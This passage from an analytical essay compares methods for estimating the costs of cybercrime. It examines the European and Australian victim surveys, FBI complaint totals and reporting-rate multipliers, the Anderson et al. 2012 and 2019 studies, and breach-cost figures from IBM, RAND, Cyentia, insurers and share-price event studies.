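Riek, Böhme and colleagues designed the survey in *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime* (2016) with this critique in mind. Between July and October 2015, interviewers telephoned random numbers in Germany, Estonia, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom, and questioned 6,394 adults who used the internet at least once a month. To get more useful answers, the researchers added 256 victims, bringing the number of victims to 1,242, and then gave them less weight so that they would not inflate the victim rate.

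The interviewers asked about seven crimes over the previous five years: theft of bank account, bank card, PayPal account or shopping account details; fraud by online sellers; extortion; and scams that trick people into sending money. They asked each victim only about the worst incident, including the money lost, the hours spent and the share recovered. The question about online sellers included goods of disappointing quality, and 2,052 people said yes. To screen out weak claims, the researchers counted only the 551 for whom this was the worst incident, who had lost money and had not got it all back.

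To limit the effect of outliers, they used the median loss instead of the mean. They fitted a smooth curve to the losses from each crime and multiplied the curve's median by the share of victims who had lost any money. For scams, 45% of victims lost money and the median was €198, which gives €89 per victim. The mean reported loss was €1,078, partly because one person reported losing €30,000, almost a third of the total for the 90 scam victims with losses. Without that answer the mean would still be about €750, so it doesn't explain most of the gap between the mean and the median.

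The median is much harder for a liar to distort, but it is the wrong average for estimating a total. Riek and colleagues call their figures upper bounds because they assumed that a victim's other incidents cost as much as other people's worst ones. That assumption raises the figures, but using the median lowers them, probably by more.

The paper also gives the means of the fitted curves, so we can check how much this matters. The table compares the published losses with losses recalculated using those means instead. All figures are in euros per adult internet user over five years and include time valued at the country's median hourly wage.

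| Country | Losses as published | Losses using fitted means | Protection costs as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 49 | 118 | 332 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 139 | 228 |
| Netherlands | 32 | 72 | 264 |
| Italy | 23 | 64 | 181 |
| Poland | 17 | 54 | 97 |
| Estonia | 14 | 45 | 42 |

The paper's main finding is that people spend far more on protection than they lose to crime. The published ratio of protection costs to losses ranges from three in Estonia to more than eight in the Netherlands. Using mean losses instead of medians lowers it to between one and four. The protection costs are also based on medians, and using means would raise them by 11% to 26%. Even without that change, people in most of the countries still spend more on protection than they lose, but by a smaller margin, and in Estonia the two costs are about equal.

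The recalculated losses are uncertain too. The fitted mean for PayPal theft, €4,425, comes from 12 people. Still, even the higher British figure is only about €28 a year. For Germany, the two methods give about €10 and €24 a year, while a 2015 study by the German Institute for Economic Research estimated the cost at €41.50 per citizen. The studies cover different crimes, which explains some of the difference.

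More than 90% of victims lost time, and 62% lost money. The time lost typically averaged six to eight hours, depending on the crime. Banks and payment companies refunded much of the money that thieves took from accounts, but scam victims got hardly anything back. The survey cost a high six-figure sum in euros, which helps explain why few researchers have repeated it.

### The Australian estimate

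The Australian Institute of Criminology used a larger sample but kept the plain estimator. In May 2019 it surveyed 11,840 adults, 1,838 from a panel recruited by random telephone calls and 10,002 from a commercial panel of volunteers. It weighted the answers to match the population. The survey covered only "pure" cybercrime, such as hacking and malicious software, and left out scams in which victims hand over their own details.

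The resulting total was A$3.5 billion for a year. The institute added the A$1.9 billion victims lost directly, the A$597 million they spent on repairs and other consequences, and the A$1.4 billion Australians as a whole spent on prevention, then subtracted the A$389 million victims recovered.

Each respondent represented about 1,670 adults. Nearly all the direct loss came from break-ins to computers and accounts, and 171 victims of these break-ins could say how much they had lost. Their mean loss was A$5,033 and their median A$300, a ratio of almost 17, well into the range that Florêncio and Herley warn about. The largest loss was A$215,000. If the person who reported it had an average weight in the sample, that one answer added about A$359 million to the national estimate, a fifth of the direct loss from break-ins.

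The largest loss reported from an attack that disrupted a device was A$90,000, yet all such losses in the sample came to only A$64,637 after weighting, because the weighting counted this victim as less than one person. With an average weight, this one answer would have added A$150 million to the estimate, more than the A$108 million that the institute published for all such losses. The estimate therefore depended on whether this person belonged to a group that was over-represented in the sample, which has nothing to do with crime.

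The survey also understates some losses. Another 134 victims of break-ins had lost money but could not say how much, and the institute counted their losses as zero. If they lost as much on average as the others, the direct loss from break-ins would be 78% higher, though people who can't remember an amount probably lost less. The institute calls its total conservative because it leaves these losses out. That may be right, but the survey can't establish it, because a single answer can change the result by hundreds of millions of dollars.

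### What victims leave out of complaints

Complaint totals don't scale up individual answers as survey estimates do, so a false claim of $25,000 sent to the FBI adds $25,000 to the total, not $1 billion. FBI analysts also review complaints where appropriate, adjust the losses and remove duplicates as far as they can. The larger errors come from victims who never complain and from costs that others leave out of their complaints.

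Ransomware shows how missing costs lower the reported losses. In 2025 the FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints with losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 each, although the victims included manufacturers, hospitals and government offices. The total leaves out downtime, repairs, amounts that victims did not state, and attacks that they reported directly to an FBI field office.

Changes in reported losses from year to year are no more reliable than the totals. Reported ransomware losses fell from $59.6 million in 2023 to $12.5 million in 2024, even though the number of complaints rose by 12%, and then more than doubled in 2025. These swings probably depend on whether a few large victims happened to state how much they lost.

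By contrast, the victim of an investment scam can add up the payments and know the loss to the dollar. Those complaints averaged about $118,000 each. Cyber-enabled fraud therefore accounts for 85% of reported losses partly because its victims can put a figure on their loss more easily than other victims can. If each ransomware complaint had included a loss of $1 million (an invented amount), ransomware losses would have totaled $3.6 billion, overtaking business email compromise as the second-largest category.

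### Scaling up for silence

The other omission, victims who don't complain, seems easier to correct. If one victim in seven reports, one can multiply by seven, which is roughly how the Consumer Federation of America reached its estimate of $148.2 billion. Its multiplier of 7.1 comes from a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which 14% of victims of financial fraud said they had reported it to the authorities.

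Other surveys give very different reporting rates. The Consumer Federation of America's original report of March 2026 lists several, ranging from 2.6% to 43%. The lowest comes from FTC research and covers reports to government agencies. The highest comes from a survey by the financial firm IPX1031 and probably includes reports to banks. A Pew Research Center poll in April 2025 found that 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack contacted law enforcement. Dividing the 2025 total by the FTC rate would give about $800 billion, compared with $80 billion using the Pew rate and $49 billion using the IPX1031 rate.

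A bigger problem than the choice of rate is that all of these surveys except one FTC analysis measure the share of *incidents* that victims report, while the calculation needs the share of *dollars*. Suppose 90 people lose $500 each and a tenth of them report it, while ten people lose $50,000 each and half of them report it. Fourteen of the 100 victims have reported, the same rate as in the 2017 survey, but their losses come to $254,500 of a true total of $545,000, or 47%. The correct multiplier is therefore 2.1. Using 7.1, the multiplier implied by the 14% rate, gives $1.8 million, more than three times the true total.

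The Consumer Federation acknowledges that victims may be more likely to report large losses, but it still applies the reporting rate for incidents to dollar losses. Victims probably are more likely to report large losses, because reporting a large bank transfer quickly can sometimes get the money back. In 2025 the FBI helped freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 thefts, which averaged almost $300,000 each. The federation calls its estimate a floor, which is doubtful if the reporting rate for dollars is much above 14%.

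Reporting also varies by crime. Riek and colleagues cite a European survey in which 79% of people said they would report bank or card fraud, but only 37% would report someone breaking into their email or social media account. The 2017 reporting rate came from individuals, yet the Consumer Federation also applies it to business email compromise, turning $3.0 billion of reported losses into $21.6 billion. The companies and other victims in those cases lost an average of $123,000, and may report at a very different rate from people who lost $500 to a fake shop.

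Some smaller problems also inflate the total. Almost $1.6 billion of the losses reported to the FBI came from complainants outside the United States, so about $11 billion of the $148.2 billion is not an American loss. The reporting rate is also old. Complaints rose from 288,012 in 2015 to more than a million in 2025, and if part of that rise came from victims becoming more willing to report, a fixed multiplier makes better reporting look like more crime.

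But the multiplier could also be too low. It covers reports to any law enforcement agency, and a victim who goes only to the local police may never appear in the FBI's figures. The 14% comes from victims who told a survey interviewer about the fraud, and those who hid it from the interviewer probably hid it from the police too. No multiplier can add back costs that victims left out of their reports. Multiplying the ransomware figure by 7.1 gives $229 million, which still includes hardly any downtime.

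### Which source to trust for which crime

Surveys work best for common crimes with small losses. Of the 712 European victims who reported losing money, 488 had lost it to online sellers, with a median loss of €50 and a mean of €174. No single answer dominates the results in a group like that. Complaint counts are much too low for these crimes because few people would report a €50 loss to the police.

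Complaints are a better starting point than surveys for investment scams and other rare frauds with large losses. A survey of several thousand people will reach only a handful of victims, so its estimate will usually be too low and occasionally much too high. The FBI's total is probably a true minimum for its complainants' losses, and all victims together could have lost two or ten times as much. The multiple is likely to be nearer the low end of that range for business email compromise, because the victim knows the exact sum and has a strong reason to report it.

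Hacking and malicious software are harder for both surveys and complaint counts to measure. Individuals often can't tell an attack from an ordinary fault, and the Australian survey has a category for people who believed, without being certain, that criminals had made their device malfunction. Such confusion can inflate a survey estimate. Both sources underestimate the cost of attacks on organisations, because consumer surveys exclude organisations and the FBI's figures exclude most of the cost of stopping work and rebuilding systems.

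## Adding up the cost one crime at a time

No single kind of source works for every crime. One solution is to estimate each crime separately from the best evidence available, as Anderson and colleagues did in 2012. Sir Mark Welland, chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence, had asked the group to set out what researchers knew, what they could reasonably estimate and what they could only guess, because so few experts believed Detica's estimate of £27 billion. Four of the group's eight members had already reviewed the available statistics in 2008 for the European Union's network security agency.

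### How the 2012 study built its table

The authors separated traditional, transitional and new crimes, and made a fourth group for infrastructure that supports many crimes at once, such as botnets. For each item they looked for the best figure for Britain or for the world. Where they had only one, they usually calculated the other from Britain's 5% share of world GDP, so a British loss of $10 million became a world loss of $200 million. They left out anything that cost less than $10 million a year worldwide. Marks beside each figure show which costs it covers and whether it is probably too high, probably too low or highly uncertain.

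The figures vary a lot in quality. One of the better ones is for fake antivirus software, which reports an imaginary infection and demands payment to remove it. Researchers obtained the internal databases of three gangs that together earned $97 million a year. Taking a twentieth of that as Britain's share gives about $5 million.

The phishing figure is weaker. An estimated 280,000 to 560,000 people a year gave their passwords to fake websites, and multiplying the higher number by $572 per victim gives $320 million. The $572 comes from one of the Gartner surveys, and the authors call it "extremely suspect" in a footnote. For advance-fee fraud, in which victims pay a small sum to release a promised fortune, they picked $50 million for Britain and said they had no real evidence for it.

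| Item | Britain, per year | World, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | $16 million | $320 million |
| Fake antivirus software | $5 million | $97 million |
| Online card fraud | $210 million | $4.2 billion |
| Lost confidence, consumers | $700 million | $10 billion |
| Lost confidence, merchants | $1.6 billion | $20 billion |
| Antivirus software | $170 million | $3.4 billion |
| Users' clean-up of infected computers | $500 million | $10 billion |
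| Firms' general defences | $500 million | $10 billion |
| Law enforcement | $15 million | $400 million |
| Tax fraud | $12 billion | $125 billion |

The figures for lost confidence are indirect losses. In a Eurostat survey, security worries kept 16% of people in Britain from banking online. A bank saves perhaps $70 a year in support costs for each customer who banks online, so the lost savings come to about $700 million a year. For merchants, the authors assume that a capable firm turns away valid orders worth 2% of its online sales because it fears fraud. The resulting estimate of $1.6 billion is probably too high because it counts the full price of every refused order, even though the merchant still has the goods and the customer can usually buy them elsewhere. The authors make this point about shoppers who avoid online stores, but they don't apply it to merchants.

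Scaling British figures up to the world adds another error. Britain ranked first among 27 EU countries for the share of internet users who reported card fraud, so multiplying British card fraud by 20 probably overstates the world total. The paper warns readers to treat such extrapolations with the utmost caution.

### Dollars per citizen, but no total

Britain had about 62 million people, so tax and welfare fraud cost roughly $220 per person a year. Fraud involving payment cards and company telephone systems cost about $10, and lost confidence added $37. Phishing cost 26 cents and fake antivirus software 8 cents. The study is known for these "tens of cents", which refer to a typical new crime. All the new crimes together earned criminals a couple of dollars per citizen.

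Anderson and colleagues put the indirect and defence costs of the new crimes at at least ten times what the criminals earned. For Britain, antivirus software, patching, clean-up, firms' defences and policing come to about $20 per citizen. The two largest items, household clean-up and firms' defences, are among the least certain. The clean-up figure of $500 million is based on a 2007 American consumer survey whose reliability they considered highly questionable. About 1.1 million British households had a computer in a botnet at some point in the year, so the figure works out at about $450 per household, roughly the price of a new computer. Yet automatic updates and antivirus software removed many infections with little effort from the owner. Anderson and colleagues then assumed that firms spent as much as households, but said they did not know whether this was right. If both figures were five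 times too high, the ratio of defence costs to criminal earnings would be about four to one.

The authors refused to print totals for the table "lest they be quoted out of context". The British figures for new crimes add up to about $170 million, which is less than online card fraud alone, and much rougher estimates elsewhere in the table are far larger than either. All the British figures together come to about $18 billion. Three-quarters of this is tax and welfare fraud, mostly by people who misstate their circumstances on forms that happen to be online, and government departments could not agree on the tax figure. The authors were reasonably sure of the orders of magnitude, and often believed their estimates were within a factor of two, but claimed nothing more precise.

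### The repeat in 2019

Seven years later, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* repeated the study, with six of the original authors and three new ones. Phones had replaced PCs as the usual way to go online, and many services had moved to the cloud, but the costs per citizen were almost the same: low hundreds of dollars for traditional crimes, tens of dollars for payment fraud, tens of cents for new crimes, and tens of dollars for defence.

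Individual crimes had changed much more. Clayton's talk on the results, *Plus Ça Change* (2019), reported that British fraud using card details without the card itself had doubled. Arango's *Evolution of cybercrime costs (I)*, a security vendor's summary of the study, reported that online banking fraud in Britain rose from £51.1 million in 2011 to £121.4 million in 2017. Business email compromise grew fastest, with losses reported to the FBI rising from $226 million in 2014 to $1.3 billion in 2018.

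Fake antivirus software had almost disappeared, though scams in which a caller pretends to repair the victim's computer were growing quickly. Criminals were making less from routing calls through other companies' switchboards. The worldwide cost of this fraud fell from $4.96 billion to $3.88 billion, largely because calls had become cheaper. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, in which the authors announced the study, adds that sales of knockoff medicines and pirated software, music and video had declined.

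Clayton attributes the stable totals to economics that had stayed the same while the technology changed. Payments had grown faster than payment fraud, so fraud took a slightly smaller share of the money spent. When one scam stopped making money, criminals moved to another. Police budgets had not changed, and criminals still rightly expected to get away with their crimes.

The per-citizen figures depend partly on how the crimes are grouped. The 2019 paper lists business email compromise among the new cybercrimes, which it estimates cost tens of cents per citizen, but losses from this crime reported to the FBI in 2018 alone came to about $4 per American. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless business email compromise is counted as payment fraud. Woods (2023) makes this objection in *Research Redux*, an academic's review on the website of the insurer Coalition, and asks which group the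 crime should go in.

Woods also criticises the ransomware figure, which the 2019 paper gives as "well over $10 million". The paper's newest data were from 2017 and showed criminal revenue of $16 million over about two years. The authors thought that victims' direct losses might be ten to a hundred times higher, or $160 million to $1.6 billion. Ransomware attacks on companies then increased sharply, and insurance claims reached billions of dollars. In 2012 the authors had dismissed large estimates of online extortion partly because a victim working with the police could trace the payment. That argument was reasonable for bank transfers, but cryptocurrency made it much weaker.

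Even a careful estimate can go wrong when others repeat it. The 2019 paper cites research that found losses of $300,000 to $1.1 million from CryptoLocker, an early ransomware program. Arango gives this as $300 million to $1,100 million, a thousand times too much. Flare's *The Changing Costs of Cybercrime* (2019), another vendor's summary, understates the losses from ransomware by reporting the criminals' $16 million in revenue as the losses.

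### What the 2025 figures add

The FBI complaint data for 2025 provide a rough test of whether the pattern still holds. Reported losses were $20.877 billion, which is $61 per person in a US population of about 342 million, or $56 if complaints from abroad are excluded. In 2015, victims reported losing about $1 billion, or about $3 per person. The number of complaints grew by a factor of 3.5 over the ten years, but the average loss per complaint grew more, from under $4,000 to $20,699. A greater willingness to report small losses therefore can't explain most of the rise.

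| Crime type | Reported loss, 2025 | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $25 |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $9 |
| Technical and customer support scams | $2.13 billion | $6 |
| Theft of personal data | $1.31 billion | $4 |
| Data breaches at organisations | $435 million | $1.27 |
| Ransomware | $32 million | 9 cents |
| Other malware | $19 million | 6 cents |
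| SIM swaps | $17 million | 5 cents |
| Botnets | $14 million | 4 cents |

Most of the crimes that only computers make possible still cost cents per person, while investment fraud, an old crime that the internet has made easier, costs tens of dollars. This seems to fit the old pattern, but the gap narrows if business email compromise and the theft of personal data also count as computer crimes, which raises that group's cost from $1.50 to $14 per person. The ransomware figure also leaves out nearly all the cost of downtime. Ransomware losses of $10 billion would be hundreds of times the figure in the table, though Woods points out that even this would come to only about $30 per American.

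Most of the recent growth was in fraud. Reported losses rose by about $8.4 billion between 2023 and 2025, and investment fraud accounted for almost half of the increase. Losses to criminals posing as government officials doubled to $798 million. The combined losses from botnets, data breaches, malware and ransomware fell from about $618 million to $501 million. Losses from business email compromise, which made up half of all reported losses in 2019 according to PYMNTS, have barely grown since 2023. Clayton had predicted that they would eventually fall as accountants improved their controls, but their growth has only slowed.

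Unreported losses could change the order of magnitude of online fraud's cost per person. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $148.2 billion is about $430 per person, at least as much as Anderson and colleagues found for tax and welfare fraud. That estimate is probably too high, but doubling the reported losses would be enough to bring online fraud above $100 per person. The pattern of 2012 and 2019 therefore seems to hold for break-ins, excluding downtime, but online fraud may have risen from tens of dollars per person to hundreds.

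### Spending on security

Anderson and colleagues cited reports that the information security industry had sales of around $20 billion a year. Malekos Smith and Lostri put worldwide security spending in 2020 at $145 billion. The two figures may cover different products, but that alone can't explain so large an increase. The figures in the 2012 table work out to about $2.70 per person in Britain for antivirus software and 24 cents for police work on cybercrime.

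Clayton listed "defence costs outweigh actual losses" among the facts that were unchanged in 2019, and put defence at roughly $100 per person against 10 cents for cybercrime in the narrow sense. If the American share of world security spending matches the country's share of world output, a little over a quarter, then Americans would spend about $38 billion, or $110 per person, even at the 2020 level of world spending, which is surely too low for today. That is about 1.8 times the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. True losses are probably more than 1.8 times the reported ones, in which case they exceed this estimate of spending.

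The comparison also mixes different problems. Firewalls and antivirus software exist mainly to stop break-ins, but do little for someone who willingly sends money to a fake trading site. The FBI's five types of cyber threat caused only $518 million in reported losses, about a seventieth of the $38 billion in spending. Even if downtime and repairs made the true losses from break-ins 20 times higher, spending would still be more than three times those losses. The claim that defence costs more than the crimes is plausible for break-ins but doubtful for online crime as a whole. Riek and colleagues also found that European consumers spent more on protection than they lost.

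### Prevention or policing

Both studies conclude from these ratios that society should spend less on anticipating cybercrime and more on catching criminals. The 2012 paper uses "perhaps" for the first recommendation and "certainly" for the second.

The best argument for the advice is that criminals can undo some kinds of defence cheaply. In 2012, gangs would infect computers to order for around $50 per thousand, or five cents each. If they infected 50 million computers a year, they would earn $2.5 million, while users worldwide spent an estimated $10 billion on cleaning up. Cleaning a computer achieves little if the botnet's owner can replace it for five cents, but an arrest might remove the owner. Anderson and colleagues also believed that a few gangs were behind many of the incidents. Inflated counts of attackers and fake websites had led some police forces to think the problem was too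 diffuse to tackle.

Relative to private defences, governments spend far less on fighting cybercrime than on fighting older crimes. In Canada in 2003, crime cost victims $47 billion, while the justice system cost $13 billion and private defences $10 billion. For cybercrime in 2012, Anderson and colleagues estimated worldwide spending of about $14 billion on antivirus software, patching and firms' general defences, against $400 million on law enforcement. Each police force has less reason to pursue online offenders, who are often in another country, than car thieves and burglars, who mostly work nearby.

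One objection is that losses may be low because defence spending is high. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Cost of Cybercrime* asks how much people would lose with no defences at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would lose $500 per person without protection and spends $100 per person to reduce this to $10. Defence then costs ten times as much as crime but is still well worth the money. But if the first $40 had reduced losses to $12, the other $60 saved only $2. The ratio of total spending to total losses is the same either way. To decide whether to cut spending, a country needs to know how much the last dollar reduces losses, which neither study measured.

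Payment fraud figures provide some evidence that prevention works. According to Arango, British payment fraud came to £731.8 million in 2017, and officials estimated that defences had stopped another £1.4 billion. That would mean almost two-thirds of attempted fraud by value was blocked. Clayton credits better analytics and "chip and PIN" cards, which require a secret number, with making fraud grow more slowly than payments. But some of the fraud moved abroad instead of stopping. After British cash machines became stricter about accepting cards without reading the chip, thieves used forged cards overseas, and fraudulent transactions there reached £93.9 million in 2010.

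The evidence for policing has the same gap, since nobody knows how much crime there would have been without arrests. Since 2022, cooperation between the FBI and the Indian police has led to more than 475 arrests over fraudulent call centres. Reported losses to the two main kinds of call centre fraud still exceeded $2.9 billion in 2025. Investment scams may be even harder to police, because many of the people who send the messages are trafficking victims forced to work by gangs in Southeast Asia. Arresting them would do little to the people who profit. Anderson and colleagues recognised in 2012 that Russia's failure to cooperate had kept spammers out of reach.

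Other police work seems to pay off quickly. In 2025 the FBI's Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people who were being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom did not know it. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. That depends on how much more they would have sent, which is uncertain, but even a tenth of it would be a large return on a phone call. Woods observes that insurers have also moved towards response, by paying for teams that help policyholders recover from attacks. This limits the damage but does not put criminals in prison, which was the main point of the original advice.

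The case for more policing is stronger than the case for less prevention. Doubling police spending on cybercrime in 2012 would have cost $400 million worldwide, 3% of the spending on antivirus software, patching and general defences. Cutting those defences by 3% might be harmless, but a firm that cut the wrong ones could lose far more than it saved. Arango argues for reallocating the money instead of cutting it. Arango's employer sells security testing and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the available evidence doesn't contradict it.

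### Costs missing from the tables

The 2012 table has no figure for industrial espionage, and the paper gives good reasons to doubt Detica's estimate. For example, thieves can't steal a patent that its owner has filed, and Microsoft already let many outside organisations read the Windows source code. In 2019 Clayton still saw no compelling evidence on the size of the losses. But readers can easily mistake a blank for zero. Alma Economics' later range for Britain works out at £14 to £123 per person, and even the lower figure is several times what criminals earned per citizen from all the new crimes in the 2012 table.

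The tables also cover few of the costs to companies. Woods notes a lack of good data on the items that cost insurers most, including business interruption, crisis response and lawsuits after a breach. Lost innovation is another possible cost. Anderson and colleagues suggested that fear of malware might push people towards devices on which one company decides what software can run, but they considered the economic effects unpredictable.

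Neither study puts a price on distress or loss of privacy. Someone whose medical records or private messages leak may never lose money, and so does not appear in a table of financial losses. Such harm is most of the cost of some physical crimes. According to British government figures from 2005, the average robbery cost £109 in stolen property, £483 in health services, £1,011 in lost output and £3,048 in distress. Distress is probably most of the cost of some online crimes too. In 2025, people under 20 sent the FBI 11,316 reports of sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. Their reported losses averaged about $115.

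## What a breach costs the firm that suffers it

Researchers have estimated what lawsuits, idle factories and departing customers cost a company by interviewing victims, collecting published losses, analysing insurance claims and tracking share prices. Their figures for a typical or average incident range from $170,000 to more than $100 million, partly because some are medians and others are means, and partly because the methods cover different costs at different firms.

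### Interviews with victims

The figure that companies hear most often comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), which is based on interviews. It gives a worldwide average of $4.99 million per breach, a record and 12% more than the year before. IBM, which sells security products, publishes the report with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. ASIS's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026), an article from an association of security professionals, misreports the global average as $6 million. IBM's press release for the report, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), gives $6 million as the average for breaches in which the attackers used AI.

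For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), researchers recruited 600 organisations that had suffered a breach and held 3,470 interviews with executives, finance staff and technicians who knew what it had cost. The interviewees marked their estimates on a number line instead of stating an amount, which protected confidentiality and encouraged more of them to answer. The estimates covered four kinds of cost: detecting the breach, notifying people, dealing with the aftermath (including legal fees and fines), and lost business.

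Lost business is the hardest of these costs to estimate. It includes sales missed while systems were down, customers who left, and damage to the firm's reputation. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, shows that leaving out such opportunity costs reduced the average American breach cost for 2017 from $7.35 million to $3.32 million. There is good reason to include them, since a firm that loses customers is worse off, but more than half of the average then depends on estimates of business that never happened.

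IBM warns that its sample is not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the results, and believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. The 2026 report covers 602 organisations, with breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records. CISA found a median of 2,200 records in a public database of 5,467 breaches of known size, so IBM's lower limit would exclude more than half of them. The upper limit excludes the largest breaches, which can dominate a total. The $4.99 million figure therefore describes medium-sized breaches at firms that agreed to take part, and multiplying it by a country's number of breaches would not give a national cost.

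Some people estimate the cost of a breach by multiplying the number of records lost by a cost per record. Ponemon's figure for 2014 was $201 per record. When the telephone company Verizon divided the losses in 191 insurance claims by the number of records lost, it got 58 cents. Much of the gap comes from differences in the size of the breaches. Investigators and lawyers may charge much the same whether thieves take 100,000 records or a million, so the cost per record falls as breaches get larger. Limits on insurance payouts also lowered Verizon's figure.

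Neither number predicts the cost of a very large breach. CISA puts the cost of the 2015 theft of 78.8 million records from the health insurer Anthem at about $376 million. Ponemon's multiplier gives $15.8 billion, and Verizon's gives $46 million. IBM tells readers not to apply its figure to breaches of millions of records. Verizon has dropped the measure, and Cyentia Institute (2020), a study by a security research firm, criticised it for fitting past losses badly.

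### Losses on the public record

In 2016 Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, analysed about 12,000 incidents from the commercial database of Advisen, a firm that collects breach notices, company filings and court documents. Only 921 of the incidents had a known cost. According to CISA, their median cost was $250,000 and their mean $7.84 million. For the 602 data breaches among them, the median was $170,000 and the mean $5.87 million.

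RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reports that a typical incident cost a firm about 0.4% of its annual revenue, and compares this with an estimate that businesses lose 5% of revenue to fraud. The costs included investigating the breach, notifying and supporting customers, and legal action.

Published losses are often incomplete. *Is Ransomware an Economically Distinct Attack Type?*, by Gurjar, Manatova and colleagues, compares two casino companies that suffered ransomware attacks. Caesars reported only the $15 million it paid the criminals, although it presumably also had to clean up its systems. MGM refused to pay, and reported almost $10 million in recovery costs and $100 million in lost business. A database that recorded both losses as published would make paying look much cheaper than it was.

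The newest large study of this kind, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), uses the same database, which Zywave now owns and which contains more than 150,000 incidents. For 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean $14 million, in 2024 dollars. One loss in 20 exceeded $32 million (the 95th percentile). The median rose with firm size, but much less than in proportion to revenue, from $357,000 at firms with revenue below $100 million to $2.2 million at firms with revenue above $10 billion. The 95th percentile rose from $9.1 million to $266 million between the same two groups.

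### Did incidents become fifteen times costlier?

Cyentia also reports that the median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, a fifteenfold increase after adjusting for inflation. If that is right, Romanosky's reassuring figures are badly out of date. But the trend varies greatly by type of incident.

| Kind of incident | Median loss, 2008 | Median loss, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | $190,000 | $2.9 million |
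| Ransomware | $156,000 | $3.2 million |
| System intrusion | $645,000 | $1.3 million |
| Accidental disclosure and insider misuse | $150,000 | $6,900 |

These figures come from trend lines. The overall median for 2024 is almost as high as the one for ransomware, which is possible only if most of that year's losses came from ransomware or some other expensive kind of incident missing from the table. Yet elsewhere in the study Cyentia gives the median of the losses recorded for 2024 as $950,000, which is a third of the trend line's value and a fivefold rise from the same starting point.

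Changes in what becomes public could explain some of the remaining rise. Most incidents in the database have no loss figure, so the median depends on which victims publish one. Cyentia suggests that the fall in accidental losses reflects laws that now force organisations to disclose even minor leaks. Disclosure may instead skew reported ransomware losses upwards, because a large company that has to stop work can hardly hide the attack, while a small one can pay the ransom quietly.

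The choice of data source can change the median loss by as much as the supposed trend does. Cyentia also looked at 2024 incidents identified by Feedly, a news-monitoring service, and found a median loss of $28.5 million, 30 times the figure from Zywave's records for the same year. CISA lists two studies from 2015 and 2016 that used different commercial databases and found medians of $1.68 million and $250,000. CISA thinks the higher figure probably reflects a focus on larger incidents, which are easier to find because they attract more media attention.

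Ransomware has very probably become much more expensive, since a twentyfold rise is hard to attribute to disclosure alone. For incidents as a whole, a rise of a few times seems more likely than a fifteenfold one. Losses fell in some industries, including retail, where the median dropped by 98%, from $6.5 million to $142,000. Cyentia thinks chip-and-PIN cards and stricter rules on card data may be part of the reason.

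### Insurance claims

Insurers have data on breach costs that firms don't publish. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, 98% of them from firms with revenue below $2 billion. Costs reached $5 million in 66 of 8,936 claims (0.7%) from these smaller firms, compared with 56 of 235 claims (24%) from larger firms. IBM's average of $4.99 million is therefore a poor guide to what a breach costs a smaller firm.

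Among claims that involved spending on crisis services, the average incident cost $325,000 at smaller firms and $11.9 million at larger ones. That is about 0.3% of average revenue for the smaller firms and 0.1% for the larger ones, even less than the share Romanosky found.

Costs in the claims have risen more slowly than Cyentia's trend would imply. The average for small and medium-sized firms was $178,000 in NetDiligence's 2019 study, as CISA reports it, and has since risen by about 80%. Cyentia's trend would imply almost a tripling over six years. For 2024 alone, the averages fell to $230,000 at smaller firms and $4.9 million at larger ones, but these figures may still rise because lawsuits can add costs for years after an incident.

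*Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), a report by the large insurer Allianz Commercial, describes a similar fall. In the first half of 2025, the severity of Allianz's claims fell by more than 50%, and the frequency of claims above €1 million fell by about 30%. Allianz credits larger companies' investment in security, detection and response. That is plausible, but half a year is a short period for judging costs that depend so much on a few large claims, and an insurer has an interest in showing that its customers are safer.

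Insured firms also differ from uninsured ones because many insurers require customers to improve their defences before selling them a policy, and help them respond to an attack. Allianz cites German industry figures in which insured losses rose by about 70% over four years, while the economic impact of cybercrime rose by 250%. So losses could be falling at insured firms and rising elsewhere, which would reconcile some of the claims data with Cyentia's trend.

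Insurance payouts don't cover the full cost of a breach either. NetDiligence found that 326 manufacturers hit by ransomware had an average incident cost of $811,000 and an average payout of $416,000. Measuring losses by payouts would miss almost half the cost.

### Share prices

If investors judge a breach correctly, the fall in the firm's market value should include every future cost, even those that no accountant has recorded yet. An event study tries to isolate that fall from everything else that moves the price. The researcher finds the day on which the public learned of the breach and collects the share's daily returns from an earlier period. Comparing them with the market's returns gives two numbers: α, the share's average daily drift, and β, how strongly it follows the market. For each day around the announcement, the calculation is then:

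expected return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 1% on the day of the news, the share should rise by 1.2%. If the share falls by 0.8% instead, the abnormal return is −2%, or a loss of $100 million for a company worth $5 billion. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a few days, averages the sums across many breaches, and tests whether the average could be due to chance.

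The average fall in a firm's share price after a breach is usually small. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025), a paper on cryptocurrency thefts, cites a review of 63 studies of security breaches that found an average abnormal return of −0.95%. The results vary a lot, though. In an early study of 43 breaches that Gurjar and colleagues summarise, the average fall of 1.9% could have been due to chance, but breaches of confidential data led to a fall of 5.4%.

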